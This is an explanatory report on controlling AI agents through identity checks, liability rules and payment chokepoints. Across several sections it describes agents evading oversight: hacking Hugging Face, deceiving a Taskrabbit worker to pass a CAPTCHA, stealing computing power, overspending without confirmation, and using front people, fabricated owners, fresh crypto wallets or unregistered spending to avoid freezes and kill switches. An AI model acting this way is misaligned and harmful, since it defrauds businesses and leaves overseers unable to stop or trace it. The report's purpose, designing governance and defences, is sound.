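In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how organisations should apply existing identity standards to agents. Executive Gov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* lists OAuth and OpenID Connect among the candidates. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper invited views on how to issue, update and revoke credentials, and on whether an agent should have a lasting identity or a new one for each task. A lasting identity lets an agent build up a record that others can check, while an identity that ends with the task is much less useful to a thief.

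More than 600 responses followed. On 27 October, Booth, two NIST colleagues and one from the research organisation MITRE set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and humans should step in when the stakes rise. A log that the agent cannot alter should record what it does.

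The tenets also separate what an agent has permission to do from what it decides to try. This defends against "confused deputy" attacks, such as the gift-card fraud, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. NIST argues that "guardrails alone are insufficient", so a fixed rule outside the model should ultimately determine access.

NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products and then a practice guide with worked examples. For now it has a list of requirements and no finished standard to meet them. (Its newer documents refer to "SI", for super intelligence, because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI.)

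The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a firmer instruction. Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer and Republican Representative Mike Lawler drafted it after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. They shared it first with Axios, which reported on it in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, dates the bill's introduction to 9 September, but on 16 September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that their sponsors had announced but not formally introduced.

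The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. An organisation that followed them would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent on its systems. It would use verifiable evidence of each agent's origin, not just the vendor's word, to establish who built and who operates it. It would also monitor agents as they run, keep tamper-proof logs of their actions, and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

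The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors, however, would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, and contractors would face the standards when bidding for new work. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet agent vendors.

The bill binds only the government and its suppliers, and it concerns only agents inside an organisation's own network. Gottheimer overstated its reach when he told reporters that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*). Agent B, on a server that its maker rents for a private business, would need no licence. The bill would do more to protect potential victims. A hospital with a complete inventory could spot a copy of Agent D running on its machines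 because the copy would not be on the list, and staff could shut it out without learning who made it.

Lawler argues that the bill is better than the alternative on offer, a pause on AI development, because a pause would not tell a hospital which agents are already on its network. That is a fair point, but a government could adopt both a pause and an inventory of agents. The bill's supporters also include companies with a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, which sells products that manage and secure the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for promoting discovery standards built on that system.

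### Proving that there is a person

Some services don't need to know who a user is. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a credential that would let people show a website that they are human without revealing anything else. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The holder can then use cryptography to prove that they have a valid credential without disclosing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two sites can't link their records of the same holder, and even the issuer can't track the holder across websites.

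The scheme relies on physical presence and cryptography, both of which are hard for AI systems to fake. It does not stop a person from using an agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for agents they send, which would let Agent A into a website that turns away anonymous bots.

Personhood credentials mainly limit how many accounts an AI agent can open. Suppose a website allows one account per credential and an agent has 1,000 copies that each need an account. If a single issuer gives each person one credential, the agent needs 1,000 people willing to lend theirs. With five such issuers, it needs only 200, because each person can hold five credentials. Having several issuers protects people from an incompetent or oppressive one, but the more issuers there are, the weaker the limit becomes.

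### False, borrowed and rented identities

All three checks depend on the link between a record and a real person, and criminals were breaking that link long before AI agents existed. In 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, published an analysis of the suspicious activity reports that banks and other firms filed in 2021. About 1.6 million of the reports, or 42%, concerned identity, and they covered $212 billion in transactions. Impersonation was by far the most common problem. The reports describe suspicions, not proven losses, and some of the attempts failed, but they still show how common such attempts are.

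A consenting front person is harder to detect than a forgery, since the documents are real and the face matches. One American case is close to what an agent would need. Christina Chapman kept company laptops in her Arizona home so that North Korean IT workers abroad would appear to be in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The employers had checked their new staff and received satisfactory work from people they never met, and a capable agent's clients would have the same experience.

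An agent might hire a person to lend it a name or a face for an identity check. Qu and colleagues note that platforms such as RentaHuman already let agents hire people for tasks in the physical world.

Shell companies make identity checks harder because they can hide their owners. The World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, in *The Puppet Masters* (2011), reviewed 213 large corruption cases and found that 150 involved at least one company or similar vehicle that hid who owned the money. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that form companies for others. Of the firms that replied, 48% failed to ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial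 owners to FinCEN.

The checks still have some value because a false identity costs money. If a front person charges $100 and the account lasts 90 days, the cost is about $1.11 a day. That is nearly five times the average iLands agent's total daily spending, so most such agents could not afford it. For one of Bottleneck Labs' agents, at $152 a day, it would be less than 1% of spending, and a fraudster would hardly notice it. Identity checks therefore do most to deter small experimental agents, which are the least dangerous, unless a bank or platform also keeps looking for fronts after the account is open.

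### Privacy and exclusion

These checks burden everyone, including the great majority who have no agent. Each business that collects identity documents has to store them or pay someone else to. Discord, a chat platform, said in October 2025 that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photographs, which it had collected largely to check ages. KYA could create a more revealing record than KYC does, because a file that links every instruction, tool call and purchase to a named principal would show what a person wanted as well as what they bought.

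Personhood credentials remove part of the privacy risk of identity checks, since a website that never receives a name cannot leak it. But the issuer may still collect biometric data at enrolment, and the privacy of the finished credential does not settle whether it should. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, issues proofs of personhood to people who let a device scan their irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting the scans in Spain.

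The other large drawback of identity checks is that they exclude people. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many more have documents that an automated system rejects, or have good reason to hide their online activity from their governments. Rules that require a person at the keyboard also exclude people who need software to operate websites for them, such as someone with a disability who uses Agent A to shop.

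The best reply is to make checks lighter when less is at stake. Gong would let an agent make a small payment to an approved supplier automatically, but would bring in a human for a new supplier, an unusual amount or a change to the agent's permissions. The same principle works for identity. A forum can accept proof of personhood, a shop can accept a credential with a $50 limit, and only a bank or a supplier of large amounts of computing needs a verified name. This reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, because people without documents still can't pass the bank's checks.

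### When nobody can answer for the agent

Agent C passed every check. Its maker, a real person with a verified bank account, signed a valid credential for it but has since died. American law ends a human agent's authority when the principal dies and the agent learns of the death, but Agent C has no way to learn of it. The maker's executor is the closest thing Agent C has to a principal, but may not know that it exists. If the agent alone holds its keys, the executor can't spend the agent's money.

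Banks periodically ask customers to confirm their details, but they may ask a low-risk customer only every few years. An expiring credential would catch Agent C much sooner if renewal required a living person and the agent's suppliers required the credential. Conway Cloud asks buyers for no identification, so it would not require one.

Hu and Fangting explore a stricter remedy through a fictional technical standard dated 2035. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, a community of verified humans elects a steward.

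They then describe how their own proposal could be abused. Thieves bribe the registry's witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agents. Worse, a rule that automatically transfers valuable property when a named person dies gives someone a reason to kill that person. Safeguards against false reports help, but they add one institution after another to a system that was supposed to need none. Finally, an agent buys personhood credentials on the grey market, hires people to pass the face scans, and names a fabricated owner and heir, with all the paperwork in order. Because this is fiction, it cannot show how likely any of these abuses are, but it does identify a real weakness in any rule that an agent must have an owner. The more a verified human identity entitles its holder to do, the stronger the incentive to fabricate one.

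Company law may give software a way past identity checks that needs no forgery. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software can already act through a company with no human members. A founder sets up a limited liability company, transfers the software and some money to it, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides, and then resigns. Model legislation on which several states base their law would dissolve the company after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads that as a default that the agreement can override.

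Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. Software could use a company's legal identity to pass as an ordinary business, and states that compete for incorporation fees have little reason to find out who is in control. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), doubted that courts would read the statutes as Bayern does. Even if Bayern is right, the company would have trouble opening a bank account, because the bank must record a human who runs it. KYC would therefore block something that company law may permit, unless the company finds someone to act as a front or does without a bank.

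Identity checks can keep an agent out even when no one can answer for it. A marketplace that demands a current credential excludes Agent D, and excludes Agent C once its credential lapses, without anyone having to find a maker. Compensation and punishment, however, require someone who can answer for the agent. As Qu and colleagues point out, expecting liability to deter people from releasing such agents assumes an owner who stays identifiable and accountable. Liability has little effect on someone who releases an agent anonymously, and none on someone who has died.

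Courts currently focus on the people behind the software rather than the software itself. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let product liability claims proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. A tiered model would extend this approach by placing duties on whoever deploys an agent and further duties on whoever operates the infrastructure that keeps it running, which for Agent C is the host. Holding a hosting company responsible for everything its customers' software does would be harsh, but much less so once someone has told the company that a particular agent is causing harm and that its maker is dead. But hosts in other countries may have no such duty, and Agent D can move to one of them.

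The law could also hold the agent itself responsible. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents limited legal personality, similar to a company's, for practical reasons and without suggesting that they deserve human rights. A victim could sue the agent, and a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. But a court order can't control software that isn't built to obey one, and a victim who won a judgment against Agent D could collect only the money that somebody was able to seize.

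Legal personhood could also shield companies from liability. Suppose a company releases 100 agents, each a legal person with $1,000, and one causes $500,000 of damage. If that agent alone is liable, the victim collects $1,000 and the company keeps whatever the other 99 pay it. Hu and Fangting instead object that personhood would ratify an agent's lack of an owner rather than prevent it. Qu and colleagues recognize the danger of a liability shield. They prefer to allow the agent's funds to be frozen or seized, while keeping liability for anyone who materially enabled the deployment or profited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

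An agent does not need to be a legal person to be covered by a bond. Agent B's maker could deposit $5,000 with an insurer before launch, and a marketplace could refuse any agent without such a deposit. If the money would otherwise have earned 5% a year, the bond costs the maker about 68 cents a day. It would cover only a tenth of a $50,000 loss, and a developer who plans to disappear will not post one unless an important supplier requires it. But the deposit would remain available after the maker's death, and if the insurer had promised to cover losses beyond it, the insurer would have good reason to check every few months that the maker was still alive.

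## Limits on agents in banks and card networks

An agent that passes an identity check still has to pay for what it buys, and a bank or card network can refuse the payment. Peter Denton argued that this power may become one of the most effective controls people have over AI in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. Denton works in the Bank's payments operations division, but the post gives Denton's views, not the Bank's.

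### The case for using payments as a control

Denton starts from the claim that money greatly increases what an AI system can do. In 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. An agent with a budget could rent computers to copy itself, or buy advertisements to change what people think. Denton describes giving an AI system money as "unhobbling", the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's term for greatly improving a finished model with little extra computing power.

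Payments also share the properties that have drawn governments to regulate computer chips. Chips are countable, a few companies dominate their supply, large clusters are hard to hide, and a supplier can refuse to sell. Denton likewise calls payments quantifiable, concentrated, detectable and excludable. If agents come to rely on firms such as Visa, Stripe and SWIFT (the network banks use to send one another payment messages), withdrawing their access could work as a kill switch. A bank can also restore access, so governments could relax the controls if fears about agents prove exaggerated.

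The idea of a chokepoint comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), in which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Any state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, and cut others off, which they called the chokepoint effect. States have used SWIFT in both ways. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with European sanctions.

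Denton points out that money-laundering and sanctions rules already work this way, and that enforcement need not be perfect if it makes misconduct difficult enough. But a payment firm that wants to cut off agents must first work out which payments come from them, a problem SWIFT did not have with Iranian banks because it knew which banks were Iranian.

Denton suggests five measures, which would restrict agents while leaving people as free to use their own money as they are now:

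| Measure | How it could work | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of wallets that agents control | Someone keeps a list of these wallets and who answers for them | Card networks register agents or their providers |
| Management of APIs | Payment firms decide which programs may connect and what each may do | Banks let approved apps read balances but not move money |
| Purpose limits and caps | An agent may pay only for certain things, or only up to a set value or number of payments | Spending limits on agents' cards |
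| Flagging and escalation | An unusual payment by an agent goes to a human | Fraud monitoring |
| Prepared powers of denial | An authority arranges in advance to cut agents off in a high-risk situation | Sanctions orders and banks' own blocks |

Denton leaves open who would run this. A central bank might hold the powers of denial where financial stability was at risk, while consumer regulators oversaw registration and industry bodies wrote the API standards. Alternatively, a new authority could do all of it.

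### How well the premises hold

Money has so far helped agents less than Denton's argument suggests. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had bank accounts and still won no customers. Agents can also do harm without paying for anything. The agent that Symantec caught stole its computing power, so closing a bank account would not have stopped it. Denton's claim that an agent without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale is therefore less convincing for agents that steal what they need.

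The size of a payment is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A $10 web address that imitates a bank's can do more harm than $1,000 of furniture. A spending cap mainly protects the agent's owner, and protecting everyone else depends more on limiting what the agent may buy.

The claim that payments are concentrated is fairly strong. Visa and Mastercard dominate payments in developed economies. Digital wallets accounted for 56% of the value of online retail worldwide in 2025, according to figures in Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag*, but many of them draw on a card or a bank account. The two networks also plan to recognise agents registered with Ant International, a Singapore payments company, and Ant plans to recognise theirs. Each network would still decide for itself on approval and risk, and the companies have given no timetable.

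The weakest assumption behind these limits is that banks can detect agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent using its owner's password looks exactly like the owner to the bank's systems. Executives at some large banks consider it difficult or impossible to spot agents and shut them off, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites an industry source who told Reuters that banks typically catch agents using customers' passwords. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, but that figure excludes any attempts it doesn't detect.

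While agents are rare, even a good detector would wrongly flag many payments by people. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a bank's 10 million daily payments, and the detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of payments by people. It would flag 9,500 payments by agents and 99,900 by people, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. The problem mostly disappears if agents declare themselves, but an agent built for fraud has no reason to do so.

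Blocking agents works only to the extent that firms act together. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that shop with its customers' card details, while cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup work for agents if the customer allows it. Mint also describes how Stripe's wallet can use a Chase card indirectly, by paying the shop with a one-time virtual card for the exact amount and then charging the customer's real card. Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency, though Denton expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to be chokepoints there.

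A payment block stops an agent's next purchase but doesn't shut down the program. If Agent B, the self-funding agent with a known maker, has paid for a month's hosting and holds $300 of model credit that it uses at $20 a day, it can run for another 15 days. Stopping it sooner would require the host or the model company to act as well. The bank can easily reverse the block, but by then the host may have deleted the customer's server over a missed payment.

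### From instruction to settlement

Card companies and their partners have already built some of these controls for shopping agents. Suppose the owner of Agent A, the shopping assistant, asks it to buy white running shoes for no more than $120. With the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard that Google developed for recording what a shopper has authorised, a card purchase would go roughly like this:

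1. The owner registers a card with the agent's provider and confirms their identity, perhaps with a passkey, a cryptographic key that a phone unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. The card network supplies a token, which stands in for the card number so that the agent never holds the real one.
2. The owner signs an "intent mandate", a digital record of the item, the price limit and any other conditions.
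3. The agent finds a pair for $95 and prepares a "cart mandate", which fixes the exact item and price. An owner who is present approves it. Otherwise, the agent generates it automatically if the shoes meet the conditions.
4. The shop checks the agent's credentials and sends the token and the amount to its own bank. The card network passes the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the owner the card.
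5. The issuer checks the account, the spending limit and any signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment.
6. The issuer pays the shop's bank through the network, usually within a few days, and the owner repays the issuer.
7. The mandates and the order confirmation remain as evidence in case of a dispute.

IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes the two mandates. It gives concert tickets as an example of why an owner might let an agent buy alone, since they may sell out before the owner can approve the order. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 of the protocol added support for these "Human Not Present" payments. The version number marks the protocol as a pre-release.

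The issuer sees every charge on the token, so it can keep a running total, which a shop can't do. A monthly limit is therefore much easier to enforce on a card than on a signed credential that an agent carries from shop to shop.

However, the issuer may not know that the shoes were supposed to be white. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, is developing a way for them to do so. American Express published its own design, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. It would give the issuer the customer's approved instructions before the agent buys anything, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that nobody has yet connected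 it to a live service.

Better records still can't capture everything the owner meant. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books a flight meeting every stated condition, but with only one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and make a connection. The owner didn't mention connection times because any human assistant would have known to allow more time. If the owner missed the connection, the mandate would prove only that the agent had followed its instructions.

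### What Visa and Mastercard require

Both networks require agents to register. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* says its framework requires agents to register and pass verification before they can make any transaction on the network. The cardholder sets the agent's permissions and limits, and purchases use tokens and passkeys. In New Zealand's first such purchase, an agent bought cinema tickets with a Westpac debit card. Mastercard says the issuer, the merchant and the merchant's bank could all see that an agent had made the payment.

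Visa released its framework on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). According to Mondaq's analysis, the company providing the agent service must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. Expelling a provider would presumably cut off every agent that depends on it, including those that followed the rules.

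Visa says its Payment Passkeys link each transaction to a verified user and an explicit instruction. It describes another product, the Trusted Agent Protocol, as a way for shops to verify agents and avoid malicious bots, since a shop's defences may otherwise block a legitimate agent. These systems are already in limited use. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that in July, agents made live purchases from four European merchants with cards from more than 30 issuers.

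Mastercard has gone further with Agent Pay for Machines, launched in June 2026, which lets one human request start a chain of automatic payments to different suppliers within a defined budget. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop that asks an agent to put the business online. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a web address and hosting, then presents a plan with an estimated cost. Agent B needs some of the same things, but the coffee shop's agent works for a business that set the task and will pay the bill.

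A card network enforces these rules through fines and exclusion, but the rules do not determine what a customer can recover from the company that provided the agent.

### Who pays for the eggs

A *Washington Post* journalist's OpenAI Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The total included a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, according to Denton. A $50 spending limit would not have prevented the purchase. In the United States, who bears the loss from such a purchase depends mainly on how the agent paid.

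| Law | What it covers | Usual result when an agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments | The customer pays if they gave the agent their credentials and had not told the bank that its authority was over |
| Regulation Z | Consumer credit cards | The customer pays if the agent had real or apparent authority, but may dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
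| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | Business payment orders and wire transfers | The customer pays if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

If the journalist had given the agent a debit card, the journalist would probably have to pay for the purchase under Regulation E. According to Mondaq's analysis, the law presumes such a payment authorised even if the agent did something its owner never intended. A credit card would give the journalist slightly more protection. The agent probably had apparent authority, but a customer who refused the delivery might be able to dispute the charge under Regulation Z. If that dispute succeeded, the shop would in practice lose the money, even though it had sold exactly what the agent ordered.

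Article 4A matters more to businesses. If a company's purchasing agent sends $31,000 to the wrong supplier and the bank has carried out every agreed security check, the company generally bears the loss, even if it never authorised the payment.

The journalist's best claim may be against the company that supplied the agent, especially if it had promised to ask before buying. No US statute deals specifically with that dispute. A court would look at the contract, what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survived. Responsibility for errors was among the most urgent issues that people in the industry raised in interviews for *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a report from the non-profit FinRegLab.

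Payment companies have begun to set their own terms for agents' transactions, mostly to the customer's disadvantage. TinyFish quotes a Visa rule that makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". From January 2027, Chase's terms will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Wells Fargo adopted a similar rule in November 2026.

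American Express has promised a more generous policy that would protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided the agent has sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer would first have to try to return the goods, and a claim might fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. The journalist would have a much stronger claim after ordering eggs "under $10" than after ordering "good" eggs.

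In the UK and the EU, the dispute might depend on the rules for strong customer authentication. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. They must also be aware of the amount and the payee. A shopper who approves an agent at set-up can't know that it will later pay $31 to a particular grocer. Solicitors Journal suggests a few ways to comply, such as reusing a token from the original authentication or letting the customer list trusted merchants in advance. Whether these are sufficient will depend on the details, and no specific guidance covers liability when an agent starts the payment. Failing to comply could be expensive for banks, because EU law generally protects customers from losses on unauthorised payments if the bank did not require strong authentication.

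### The September hearing in Congress

On 2 September 2026, US lawmakers discussed some of these questions at a general hearing on growth and financial innovation, rather than one about AI agents (House Financial Services Committee, *Strengthening the American Economy*, 2026). The witnesses came from the New York Stock Exchange, the Florida Bankers Association, the Mises Institute, The New School and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC.

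Circle's president, Heath Tarbert (2026), told the committee in *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* that software agents can already start transactions within mandates and spending limits set by humans. He said that this increases demand for payment systems that can apply such conditions automatically, and that it should not remove legal identity, human accountability or supervision. Circle sells payment infrastructure for agents, so it would benefit from this demand.

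Republican Representative Bryan Steil asked whether the "settlement triggers" for agents' payments, the conditions under which software releases the money, need more work. Tarbert agreed that they do, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*. Democratic Representative Bill Foster was more concerned with identity, and argued that every agent operating in finance needs a legally traceable person behind it. In separate remarks in his office's *AI agents raise new questions around liability*, Foster asked whether the law is ready for a payment that goes wrong because an agent did something unauthorised. For now, US law usually seems to protect the bank and leave the customer and the agent's provider to argue over who is liable.

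### Why the controls fit Agent A better than Agent B

Card controls suit Agent A because it has an owner, a card and a set of instructions. The issuer can enforce the agent's spending limit and cancel its token, and the owner can dispute a charge. Even if the agent misbehaves, the loss is usually capped and falls on someone the bank knows.

Agent B is subject to these controls only when it deals with a bank or a card company. If its clients pay by card into its maker's account, the payment processor can suspend that account. If it uses a card to buy model credits, the issuer can decline the charge. But if clients pay it in stablecoins and it pays its host the same way, no card issuer sees either transaction. Its maker could make it much easier to control by putting all its spending on a registered card with a limit, but a maker who wants it to withstand interference would keep its spending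 off such a card.

If the maker died, a bank that learned of the death would freeze the maker's account and card, but Agent C could keep spending from its own wallet. Agent D, the group of ownerless copies, has nobody who could register it honestly, so it would need a stolen card or a borrowed account to enter the card system.

### Wrongful blocks and private power

Private companies already hold much of the control over agents' payments, and their reasons for using it go beyond safety. In October 2026, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents", and Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. These concerns are reasonable, particularly if agents use customers' passwords.

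But an honest agent could also cost the banks a lot. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could move idle money to an account that pays 3% or more. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents. A block may protect customers' savings, the bank's profits or both, and customers can't easily tell which.

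A federal rule might have limited the banks' discretion. In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data with companies that customers authorise, and barred them from charging for it. A federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The bureau is now reconsidering who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge fees. According to National Law Review, the outcome and the card networks' standards will probably shape what agents may do.

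The card networks also influence how those standards are written. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, and Mastercard contributed a related system for recording users' instructions. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop both, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The networks have the expertise, but they earn fees from card payments, so they have little reason to make it easy for agents to pay in other ways.

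Losing access can ruin a small company. Several years ago, a bank threatened to block Cushion, a start-up whose software logged in to customers' accounts and disputed their fees. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reports that the bank wanted Cushion to use an approved intermediary instead, but Cushion's founder feared this would stop it from disputing fees. Payment firms may also turn people away for reasons unrelated to risk. In March 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission warned four payment companies not to deny service because of customers' political or religious beliefs, PYMNTS reported.

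Heavy use of a chokepoint can also weaken it. Farrell and Newman warned that the more a state exploits its control of a network, the more reason others have to build a replacement. Similarly, if banks block Agent A as readily as a fraudster's bot, ordinary users will have a reason to move to payment systems that banks don't control.

Banks can limit the damage by suspending an agent's token without freezing its owner's account. A mistaken suspension might then delay a shoe purchase, whereas a frozen account could stop the owner from paying rent. This works only if the agent has its own token. If it logs in with its owner's password, the bank may have to lock them both out. The owner also needs to know who blocked the agent and how to challenge the decision, but Denton's five measures do not include a right of appeal.

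## Crypto wallets and stablecoins

An agent that holds its own cryptocurrency can pay without a bank or a card, so bank and card-network controls do not apply to it. This is the most serious objection to governing agents through payments. However, the money can usually still be frozen, because agents mainly use stablecoins and the companies that issue them can freeze them. The agent also has to find someone willing to sell it computing power.

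### A wallet without a named owner

A bank account starts with an application, and a wallet starts with a random number. The wallet software picks a private key $k$ from about $2^{256}$ possibilities, a number with 78 digits, and calculates a public key

$$K = kG$$

where $G$ is a fixed point on a mathematical curve. A computer can get from $k$ to $K$ in a fraction of a second, but nobody has a practical way to get back. A shortened form of $K$ serves as the wallet's address. All this works offline, costs nothing and involves nobody else, so a program can do it as easily as a person can, and can make another thousand wallets straight afterwards.

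To pay someone, the agent signs a message that gives the recipient and the amount. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and the balance. They do not require a name, and their checks cannot distinguish a person's signature from a program's.

Bitcoin needs nothing more than this, but a stablecoin adds another layer. The US Treasury's financial crime bureau and its sanctions office describe it in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule. The issuer puts a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, in charge of a ledger showing how many tokens each address owns. The wallet's key only lets the agent ask this contract to move tokens. If the issuer can block addresses, a transfer of $a$ tokens from address $x$ to address $y$ typically needs a valid signature and

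$$b_x \geq a, \qquad x \notin F, \qquad y \notin F$$

where $b_x$ is the sender's balance and $F$ is the issuer's list of frozen addresses. That is why an agent's keys do not protect it from a freeze.

An agent's maker can also write limits into a wallet. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it starts spending unusually fast. These would suit Agent B, the self-funding agent with a known maker, but an agent that creates its own wallet can leave them out.

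### How x402 works

The web has had an error code meaning "Payment Required", number 402, since the 1990s, and hardly anyone used it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built a payment protocol called x402 around it, and then set up a foundation for it with the internet company Cloudflare, as described in Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. Suppose Agent B wants a company's credit record that costs two cents. Following the steps in Cloudflare's *x402*, the purchase would go like this:

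1. The agent asks the seller's server for the record.
2. The server replies with the 402 code, the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment of two cents and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the payment itself or has a company called a facilitator do so, and the tokens move on the blockchain.
5. The server sends the record and a confirmation of payment.

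The agent never opens an account with the seller. Coinbase says its facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on two blockchains, an average of about 28 cents each. The total is tiny for a payment system, but cards would struggle to handle such small payments. *The Agent Economy* puts a card processor's minimum fee at 30 cents plus a percentage, which is more than the average x402 payment. Coinbase charges a tenth of a cent per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month.

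A facilitator could serve as a chokepoint, and Coinbase's already declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. But a seller can easily avoid that facilitator. Circle notes in its guide to x402 that the server may verify payments directly, and Fireblocks' *x402 ecosystem* adds that any compliant facilitator can settle any compliant payment. The screening also depends on an address's history, which a new address lacks. Agent D, the group of ownerless copies, could get past the screening with a new wallet unless the first deposit came from a wallet that investigators already knew.

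### Freezing the tokens

An issuer that blocks an address stops its holder from moving or redeeming the tokens there. Some issuers can also "burn" tokens (remove them from circulation) and issue the same amount to a victim of theft. Wu (2026) warns in *Where AI meets blockchain* that an agent's blockchain payments cannot be undone. That is true for the agent, but an issuer can sometimes reverse the payment.

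Seizures and freezes can involve large sums. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice went to court to claim $225.3 million in stablecoins from a network that had allegedly used hundreds of thousands of transactions to hide the proceeds of investment fraud. FinCEN and OFAC also cite a $61 million seizure announced in February 2026. AMLBot, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, found that between 2023 and 2025 Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses and Circle froze about $109 million at 372 addresses.

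These figures average roughly $450,000 per address for Tether and $290,000 for Circle. Bottleneck Labs' agents started with $300. Some freezes may have been small, but issuers have mostly frozen sums about a thousand times larger than a typical agent's. Agents also favour Circle's USDC, according to Wu, and Circle has frozen much less than Tether.

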